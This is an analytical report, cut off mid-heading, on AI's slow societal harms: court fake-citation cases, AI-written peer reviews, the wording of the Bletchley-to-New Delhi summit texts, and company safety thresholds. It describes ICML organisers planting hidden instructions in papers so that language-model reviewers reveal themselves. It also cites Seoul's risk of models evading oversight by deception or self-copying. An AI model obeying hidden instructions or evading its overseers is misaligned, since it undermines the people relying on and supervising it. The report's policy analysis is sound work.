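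Hartzog and Silbey's first concern is that AI erodes expertise. Junior lawyers learn to judge cases partly by reading many of them. If software prepares every summary, the firm may get adequate work for years and then find that its senior lawyers cannot tell when the software is wrong. They also fear that automation removes the moments when someone stops to object. A committee that argues over a decision may be slow, but the argument exposes mistakes and makes particular people answerable for the result. Finally, employees who take their questions to a machine talk less to one another, so they get less practice disagreeing with colleagues and feel less committed to the institution's purpose.

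Hartzog and Silbey concede that many institutions were slow and fragile before AI arrived. They also discuss other researchers' proposal that public offices use AI only where a named human remains accountable and staff can check the system's work. They doubt that offices short of money and time would keep to such rules, and conclude that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". This conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. The temptation to save money and time explains why some offices would use AI badly, but a court could forbid AI in judgments and still allow it for scheduling.

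### Why the decline might not happen

According to a 2026 review by Paul Horwitz in the law journal Jotwell, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work and neglect how they do work. For the many people who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed legal advice from a chatbot is often no advice at all. A fair test would compare a real court before and after it adopted a particular tool, and might show that some tools improved it.

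Horwitz mentions another objection, that newspapers survived the move from typewriters and typesetting machines to computers and gained from it. He replies that Hartzog and Silbey are concerned with the human relationships and rules inside a newspaper, which new printing methods could leave unchanged. Horwitz himself suspects that AI is accelerating a decline that began without it, since public trust in American institutions had been falling in polls for years. If so, a further fall in trust would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

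Jedlička makes the most detailed criticism of the gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as driving history and people as onlookers. In their accounts, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and they say little about negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow or reverse a trend. Societies tend to fight over disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects more such conflict because the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals who know how to organise.

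Expectations can also change the outcome. A rumour that a bank will fail may cause a run that makes it fail. A widely believed warning that AI will disempower people could instead lead them to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before AI reaches any technological threshold.

He adds that societies are unlikely to all decline in the same way and at the same pace. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A single political decision can also set a technology's course for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did when it settled a dispute between railways over track width.

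This objection is strong against a smooth, uniform decline but weaker against the underlying mechanism. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won restrictions on AI because studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes become less effective as employers need fewer of the strikers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed fairly early, and much of the disagreement is about whether people will organise while they still have bargaining power. Differences between countries may not offer protection either, because Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep humans in charge to come under pressure from rivals that do not.

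People might also notice the problem and fail to act on it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises will keep drawing money and experts away from slow ones until governments lose the ability to plan ahead. In the paper's simulation, institutions decline beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with ordinary safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

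The history of adaptation can support either side. Europe adjusted to the printing press, but the press also helped spread the Reformation, and Jedlička considers it a plausible factor in the wars that followed. In Britain, real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, according to Irwin and colleagues. Workers did eventually gain from industrialisation, but many who lived through the change died before then. Jedlička himself warns of survivorship bias, because only the societies that survived earlier upheavals can draw lessons from them. None of those societies faced machines that could do most human thinking.

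### Invented citations in court

Courts are one place to look for these effects. Here, an institution is under strain when AI gives it more work or more errors to catch. Strain can lead to institutional erosion, but it can also lead an institution to improve its checks.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. Before the spring of 2025 he was finding about two cases a week, and by that autumn two or three a day. The total passed 1,000 in the first half of 2026. More than half the cases involve people without a lawyer, the group for whom Perlman thinks AI assistance may be better than nothing.

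Opponents and judges have to spend time looking for decisions that don't exist. In one claim before the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 decisions cited were fictitious. This is clear evidence of strain on the courts. But Charlotin can count only the errors a court noticed, so each entry is also a case where checking worked. Some of the increase may come from judges looking harder. The numbers are also small compared with the hundreds of thousands of cases that reach US federal district courts every year.

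A few court cases come closer to institutional erosion. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two court decisions that do not exist. An appeals court overturned the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer who had drafted it, noting that AI had probably produced the citations. The next month, two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI to draft the rulings, which had gone out without the usual review.

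In those cases, the part of the court that is supposed to catch such errors failed, but lawyers or higher judges still found the mistakes and the courts corrected them. Proving erosion would require evidence that more wrong rulings now survive, or that litigants trust the courts less because of AI. Charlotin's database cannot provide either. An audit of randomly chosen rulings, including ones that nobody had challenged, would come much closer.

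### Machine-written peer reviews

Before a scientific journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks other researchers to judge the work. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) compared word frequencies in these reviews with those in known human and machine writing. From this, it estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, but it found no comparable change in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. AI use appeared higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that overworked reviewers were using it to save time.

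More recent figures are higher. In November 2025, Pangram Labs examined about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It classified 21% as written entirely by AI and found signs of AI use in more than half. Pangram sells AI-detection software, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. It also measured something different from Liang and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. Machine-learning researchers use AI tools more than most scientists, and their conferences receive very large numbers of papers.

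Machine-written peer reviews harm a conference if they lead it to choose worse papers or leave authors without a reasoned answer to their objections. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 tended to give higher scores. Borderline papers with such a review had a 4.9-percentage-point higher chance of acceptance than similar papers without one. The researchers matched papers on known characteristics but could not assign AI use at random, and higher scores do not show that the accepted papers were worse.

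Perlman's question about the baseline applies to peer review too, because human reviewing was already unreliable. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. AI feedback may even improve reviews. In *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive automated feedback on vague or unprofessional comments. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and the revised versions were usually more informative. Reviewers still wrote the reviews and decided what to change.

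Conferences have also begun to enforce their rules on AI use. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in papers that caused language models to put telltale phrases into any review they wrote. The organisers caught about 500 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected nearly 500 papers connected with them. The method catches people who paste a whole paper into a chatbot but misses more careful users. Repeating the NeurIPS experiment with one committee that used AI and one that did not would show whether AI changes which papers a conference accepts. It would take longer to find out whether young researchers who never write a review without AI still learn to judge a paper.

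## What the summit declarations say, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have tried to act earlier than courts and conferences, which drew up rules on AI after it had begun to cause them trouble. They held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each produced a joint text. At most, these texts name some of the eight harms as risks. The latest, from New Delhi, names none of them.

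The summit texts are not binding, so this section counts a clause as tying a harm to a duty only if someone promises a specific action that others could later check. "We encourage" and "we recognise" do not meet this test, and neither does a promise to "address" a problem without saying how. General references to human rights could cover almost any harm if read broadly. This section treats them as invoking the value at stake in dehumanising treatment and loss of autonomy, because human rights law protects people's standing as persons and their freedom of thought. This reading is generous, since none of the texts contains the word "dignity" or mentions human autonomy.

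### Bletchley: everyday risks and frontier risks

Britain convened the first summit on the safety of the most capable AI models. On its opening day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.

The third paragraph covers most of the societal issues. Signatories recognised that a long list of matters "needs to be addressed", including human rights, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation and privacy. They also noted "unforeseen risks" from systems that can manipulate content or generate deceptive content. They called all these issues "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. They welcomed work under way in other forums, but did not say who should address the issues and took on no particular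 task themselves.

The fourth paragraph opens with "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". In it, the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk. It consists of building a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and developing national policies, including tools for safety testing.

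Of the eight harms, only the third, manipulation and degraded public information, appears in both paragraphs. The fourth paragraph refers to it as disinformation, which frontier systems "may amplify". Bias also counts as a named risk, but it appears only in the earlier list, so the agenda does not cover it unless a government chooses to treat it as a frontier risk.

In a later sentence, signatories encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". This looks more demanding because measurement is the fifth level of the scale, but it refers to measuring what a model can do, and the governments only encouraged it.

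Loss of work and institutional erosion are harder to classify. The signatories listed employment, education and justice among the areas of daily life where AI is already used, and wrote that it "poses significant risks" there. A risk in employment could be a biased hiring program or the closure of a whole office, and a risk in justice could be a wrongful arrest or a court that no longer works. Because the signatories did not specify which risks they meant, neither loss of work nor institutional erosion counts as named.

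### What delegates discussed at Bletchley

The British government also published a *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A chair's summary is the host's account of a meeting, which by convention nobody else has to approve. This one covers much more of the list. Some participants suggested that AI's effects on society might pose "an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". Others worried that false narratives could threaten elections, that AI would increase inequality and discrimination, and that a few companies would dominate the market. Several wanted action against interference in elections in the near future.

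The Bletchley declaration mentions neither democracy nor market concentration. The chair's summary names concentration of power as a risk and comes close to naming institutional erosion, but it is not an agreed text, and a "suggestion" in it may have come from one delegate or many. The British government also recorded that participants disagreed about which risks to put first, and noted that work on frontier risks need not exclude work on existing harms.

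Timing also played a part, because what delegates said on the second day came too late to affect the declaration, which governments had agreed by the end of the first.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the discussions into four categories: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the spread of AI through society. The last included bias, job loss, economic concentration and disinformation, and it caused the most argument during and after the summit. Critics feared that a focus on frontier models would draw attention away from discrimination and what CSIS calls "dehumanized automation". Kamala Harris, then US vice president, took up this criticism in a speech at the American embassy on the first day, and many civil society groups did the same outside the summit. She asked whether it was not "existential" for a pensioner to lose a healthcare plan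 because of a faulty algorithm.

According to CSIS, delegates also agreed to draw up a list of decisions that people should never leave to AI, but none of the four summit texts contains one. They discussed the list as a precaution against losing control of AI, but it could also have protected people from other harms. If it had included refusing a welfare claim or sentencing a defendant, it would have kept a human official answerable in areas where many parts of the public service are now automating.

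### Seoul: thresholds for two kinds of risk

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts and an annex on scientific cooperation. The Australian Department of Industry reproduces all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer Ministerial Statement on the second. China did not sign either text.

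The leaders called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". No other passage in the four summits' agreed texts invokes the values that institutional erosion would undermine. The leaders also wanted policies that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity", which cultural homogenisation would reduce. This goal also relates, less directly, to discrimination. They presented all of these as things to promote and did not say that AI could damage them.

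The ministers first called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", then turned to risks that might be "severe" and to thresholds for them. A severe-risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises to add safeguards or halt. The ministers acknowledged that governments had a role in working out where to set these thresholds, and gave two examples of what might cross them.

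The first was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, by "manipulation and deception", or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

The ministers at Seoul therefore placed manipulation in the most serious category of risk, but they had in mind only a model that deceives the people supervising it. A model that persuades a million voters of something false on its owner's instructions would not fit that description, because it would not be evading anyone's oversight. The Seoul texts do not mention disinformation or use the word "bias", though both were in the Bletchley text six months earlier.

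The ministers suggested that an assessment of frontier models might consider "deployment contexts" and "reach", meaning roughly where people use a system and how many people use it. An assessor could apply both criteria to a chatbot that flatters a very large number of users. But the ministers gave no such example, and they described the thresholds in terms of capabilities, which a developer can test in a laboratory before release.

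They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. This is the closest any of the four summits came to a duty, since it has an actor, a task and a deadline, but it is still weaker than a promise. The French summit's statement does not mention thresholds. Companies had made their own threshold pledges in Seoul.

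More surprisingly, the ministers attached no warning when they recognised the "transformative benefits" of AI in administration, welfare, education and healthcare, including "automated procedures that enhance citizen experience". The Netherlands was one of the signatories, and its government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal three years earlier. Automated procedures can shorten a claimant's wait, but the Dutch families had needed an official who could explain the decision, which a faster procedure would not have given them.

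According to China Daily, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Seoul summit for global tools to govern AI with "human rights, human dignity, and human agency front and center". Both of the summit's main texts mention human rights, but neither mentions dignity or agency. The ministers used "autonomous" only to describe machines.

### Paris: jobs, markets and information

France widened the agenda and renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention weapons, catastrophic harm or loss of control. It praises the earlier summits' work on safety in one sentence, and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. It focuses on access, energy, jobs and markets.

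On work, they wanted AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". They recognised a need to know more about AI's impact on jobs, through a network of observatories that would help countries "better anticipate AI implications for workplaces, training and education". This clause comes closer than most to the fifth level because observatories measure things. But the signatories did not list job loss among the things to measure, nor did they say who would set up the network, when, or what anyone would do with its findings. A government could claim to have followed the statement by setting up an observatory that counts new vacancies. On the scale, the clause invokes good work as a value.

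The signatories listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities. No other summit's agreed text names any part of the fifth harm, concentration of power. The signatories put this priority in the same bullet point as making innovation thrive, so their concern was apparently that dominant companies would crowd out competitors. That is a different problem from a company being strong enough to resist its government. Even if a competition authority kept five AI companies in business, together they might still have more influence over policy than voters do.

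The Paris statement uses the word "risks" only once, where the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The only danger they describe as a risk is therefore non-physical. They also mention gender equality and the need to "narrow the inequalities", but they don't suggest that AI might discriminate against some groups.

Fifty-eight countries signed, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), and Business Standard (2025) also lists the European Union and the African Union as signatories. Some non-governmental bodies signed too, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

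The reasons a British government spokesperson gave were that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The text covers only civil uses of AI, not military ones. Britain objected to what the text left out, and did not publicly object to its clauses on jobs, markets or information.

The US government published no comparable explanation, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit makes its position fairly clear. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also attacked governments that restrict what adults may read because officials consider it misinformation. That criticism comes close to targeting the statement's clause on information integrity. Vance did not say that this clause kept the United States from signing, and the general objection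 to regulation may have been reason enough. Still, US officials could see support for censorship in a phrase that France regarded as a modest promise, and this makes the third harm harder to name than it was at Bletchley.

There was little room to bargain in Paris. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had voted for the statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The voting procedure had begun on 5 February.

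The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft from 7 February. Its clauses on work, markets and information match those in the final statement, but one sentence on governance differs. The participants "have worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance in the draft, but only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums in the final text, apparently because someone was unwilling to claim even the work towards a mapping.

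### New Delhi: a declaration without risks

The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the signatories at the fourth summit. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the New Delhi Declaration and reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including these two, China and the EU.

India organised the declaration around seven pillars, each of which pairs a general aim with a voluntary project or document:

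- access to AI resources, with a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI
- economic growth and social good, with a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy
- secure and trusted AI, with a shared store of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices
- science, with a network of research institutions
- social empowerment, with a platform for exchanging experience
- human capital, with guiding principles on reskilling and a playbook on training workers
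- resilience, innovation and efficiency, with principles and another playbook on energy and infrastructure

The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety", "bias" or "human rights". It uses "democratic" and "democratising" to refer to spreading the technology widely, not to elections or parliaments. The only drawback of AI that the signatories acknowledged is a physical one, its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

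The declaration therefore lists no societal harm as a risk, though concern about two of them remains in its values. The hope that AI will "uplift all sections of society" implies a concern for equal treatment, and the pillar on human capital concerns people's place in the labour market. The principles for reskilling workers show that governments expect jobs to change, but the signatories described reskilling as preparation for "a future AI-driven economy" and did not mention that some people may lose by the change.

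The obvious place for a warning in the New Delhi declaration is the pillar on security, where the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had written that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". Whether or not the Indian drafters were working from that sentence, their version refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and calls the work important rather than urgent.

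The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to member states on 10 February, matches the final text apart from spelling, grammar and the blank spaces for the number and names of the countries. Any bargaining had therefore finished at least nine days before the delegates gathered, which does not support the suspicion that governments cut the warnings at the last minute to bring the Americans back. However, the cover note calls the draft "revised", so an earlier version existed and may have contained the warnings. India may also never have proposed any.

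### How consensus shapes the wording

Countries adopt summit texts by consensus, so a text goes ahead once no government still taking part objects. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask for a change or, as Britain and the United States did in Paris, refuse to sign. A host who wants many signatures has good reason to give way, and diplomats have established ways to make such concessions easy.

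Governments can soften a commitment by choosing a weak verb or adding a qualifier. To "take note of" a document is to acknowledge that it exists without approving of it, and the New Delhi signatories did so six times. They also used the word "voluntary" ten times. At Bletchley, governments resolved to act on frontier risks "as appropriate" and accepted that their policies might differ with "national circumstances". In Seoul, ministers stressed the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but only "in accordance with each state's obligations". Israel could sign this wording even though it has never joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

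Abstract terms also help governments with different policies sign the same declaration. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared how the two governments described the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Liu found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it. "Human-centric" and "fairness" allow the same ambiguity. In Paris, governments that censor newspapers and governments that protect them both promised to defend "information integrity".

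These factors explain why the texts are vague, but not why biological weapons got a detailed clause in Seoul while failing institutions got none. Existing law is part of the reason. CSIS expected agreement on biological weapons to be fairly easy on the grounds that every country at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. In fact, all but Israel did. Drafters could refer to an existing rule on biological weapons, but they would have had to write a new one for institutional erosion.

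Who is being accused probably matters too. The ministers in Seoul wrote about weapons in the hands of "non-state actors", who were not there to object. CSIS noted that the cybersecurity discussion at Bletchley also seemed limited to non-state actors, although China was a major concern for many cybersecurity specialists in Washington. For several of the eight harms, the likely culprit is a government. A clause warning that states may use AI to deny their citizens a hearing, or to escape the control of courts and voters, would describe things some signatories have done and others may wish to do.

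The Seoul texts fit this explanation. Eleven like-minded signatories mentioned democratic values and the rule of law. A day later, a group of 28 that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda adopted a much longer text containing neither phrase. But even the eleven described democracy as something to promote and did not say that AI might weaken it, so a smaller group does not guarantee a stronger clause.

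The need for consensus does not by itself explain what the New Delhi declaration left out. The United States and China endorsed both that declaration and the Bletchley one, which named bias and deceptive content as problems, so a text can include such harms and still win both countries' support. By 2026 there were three times as many endorsers, but the host and the American government had also changed. Britain had built its summit around safety, while India built its own around access to the technology. President Trump, who took office in January 2025, has generally opposed regulation. The published texts do not show which change mattered most. A later summit could restore what New Delhi left out if the main cause was the host or the American government, but this would be harder if it was the number of endorsers.

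### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States are home to most of the leading AI developers, and an agreement between two governments requires less compromise than one among 88. Their talks on AI began with a narrow common interest. Both countries were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs when Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue with Washington, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

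In September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced more detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would meet to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting due by November, and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose.

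US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the agenda items as the incident channel and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working yet.

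Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions. This resembles one of the decisions that delegates at Bletchley had discussed reserving for humans. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control".

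The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, and this was still true on 21 November. Neither the KJZZ nor the Rediff report on the leaders' meeting mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

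"Risks and benefits" could include any of the eight harms, but neither government has named one. The phrase about human judgment comes closest to mentioning autonomy, although Bessent was talking about people's control over the technology. A country's generals could keep control of AI while its citizens gradually stopped making decisions for themselves.

The two governments could not use the incident channel for most of these harms, even if both wanted to, because officials can report only specific events. A fake image of an attack would be one if it put an army on alert, but a gradual decline in the quality of court rulings would produce no single event to report. The wider dialogue has no such limit, so the two governments could raise slow harms there if they chose to.

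### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead its organisation with a budget of nearly six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The guiding themes are innovation and trust. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the responsible Swiss minister, is aiming for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates.

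Rösti has given two different impressions of what it might contain. In July 2026 he spoke in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the Paris signatories had committed to starting. He represented the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that Switzerland chairs this year. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he asked governments to recognise arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. No summit text has yet named the weakening of institutions as a risk.

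At an industry forum in Bern he sounded more like the hosts in New Delhi. He told Blick that he did not want to stifle innovation, and he prefers to let companies set most of the standards for trustworthy AI. He also argued that Switzerland's institutions and direct democracy can absorb risks without heavy regulation. That argument assumes that the institutions stay healthy, which he had questioned in his July speech.

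The two positions are compatible, because a declaration can name a harm without regulating anyone. But Rösti made the July speech on behalf of forty governments that had already chosen to promote human rights online, and in Geneva he will need the agreement of many governments that have not made that choice.

### The four summits compared

The table gives the highest level each harm reaches in the texts governments agreed at each summit. It leaves out the Bletchley chair's summary, which only the host wrote, and combines the Seoul Declaration with the Ministerial Statement.

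Some entries could be classified differently. This report counts manipulation as a named risk at Seoul, although the ministers meant only the deception of a model's overseers. New Delhi's pillars on "social empowerment" and "democratising" AI resources could count as values that oppose loss of autonomy and concentration of power. This report marks both harms as absent because the pillars concern access to AI, and people can have cheap access to a system that makes their decisions for them or that a single company owns.

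| Harm | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising treatment | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Absent |
| Loss of autonomy | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Absent |
| Manipulation and degraded public information | Named as a risk | Named as a risk (deceiving overseers only) | Named as a risk | Absent |
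| Institutional erosion | Absent | Invoked as a value | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Named as a risk (market concentration only) | Absent |
| Discrimination | Named as a risk | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value |
| Loss of work and its social role | Absent | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value |
| Cultural homogenisation | Absent | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value | Absent |

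## What AI companies have promised, and why their thresholds miss slow harms

At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen AI developers promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk while ministers were still discussing where such thresholds might lie. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu among them. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page for the text. Unlike a summit, these companies can change a product before anyone uses it. But their detailed promises concern severe risks, and the thresholds they have written since suit sudden disasters much better than slow decline.

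### Two kinds of promise in Seoul

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. In the numbered paragraphs of the commitments, companies promise to:

- assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close each model comes
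- explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep it below them

They also promise to give people responsibility and resources for this work and to tell the public how it is going.

Societal risks appear in a separate, unnumbered list of "current best practices", where the companies promise "to prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems". The companies don't have to set thresholds for these risks, publish what they find or change a product in response. "Societal" is not defined, so a company could keep this promise by studying AI in schools without ever studying AI in courts.

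The same list contains one more concrete promise relevant to the eight harms, that companies will develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images come from AI. Such tools might have exposed the fake picture of the Pentagon. The promise does not cover text, which is what chatbots mostly use to persuade people.

The signatories did not define "severe" either, so a company could have set a threshold for damage to elections or to users' judgement. But under the text, it must be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which favours harms for which tests exist. Weidinger and colleagues had found very few tests for harms to autonomy.

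### How a company turns a risk into a safeguard

The procedure is easiest to follow in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). Suppose the company worries that a model could help a small group with modest resources make a biological weapon. Its staff work out the minimum capabilities a model would need to give that help. This minimum is the threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level.

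Testers then check how close a model is to the critical level. They set an alert threshold low enough that a model should not reach that level unnoticed between rounds of testing. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by monitoring accounts. Once a model has reached the critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the safety case before the company releases the model to the public.

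OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows that thresholds can constrain a company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the higher of its two levels. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described urgent work on monitoring and containing models during training. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks.

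These thresholds measure what a model can do, and staff consider the amount of harm only when deciding which abilities to worry about. That makes sense for weapons, because people who want to build them often lack the expertise. But many slow harms require no new ability. Chatbots can already flatter their users and draft court rulings, and the damage depends on how many people rely on them, for how long and for what. A developer that waits for a new capability before acting could wait indefinitely while the harm grows.

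### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Under the December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, it graded models from "low" to "critical" in each category. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as medium, just above low.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives five criteria for tracked risks, which should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI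 might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter.

OpenAI's explanation was that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. He thinks OpenAI has in mind only ordinary, reversible kinds of persuasion, and he does not expect the danger to stay that way as models improve. OpenAI is right that a developer cannot see a whole influence campaign from its laboratory, but it still tracks cybersecurity, even though the damage from a cyberattack also depends on outside factors such as how quickly hospitals update their computers.

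The five criteria would exclude most of the harms on this report's list, though not because they are slow. Institutional erosion is plausible and could be severe. A risk needs to be only instantaneous *or* irremediable, and institutional erosion might be irremediable if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose the means to reverse it. It fails because nobody has a good measure of it, and perhaps also because it isn't new, since trust in many institutions was falling before chatbots existed. Researchers can measure discrimination, but it is hardly new. They can measure sycophancy too, but one bad piece of advice about a quarrel would not count as severe.

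In 2026, OpenAI again included manipulation in its documents because of legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with a Californian law on frontier AI and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains that developers who follow the code must always count harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in the EU's sense. OpenAI's definition of manipulation includes election interference and coordinated campaigns that "undermine democratic processes".

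OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It has no such tiers for manipulation, and calls its approach there "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. That could well be true for a slow harm, because a pattern across millions of conversations cannot show up in a laboratory. But without tiers, nobody outside the company can tell in advance what finding would make it act. Monitoring for influence operations also means looking for people who misuse the product, so it could easily miss a chatbot that flatters ordinary users.

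### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

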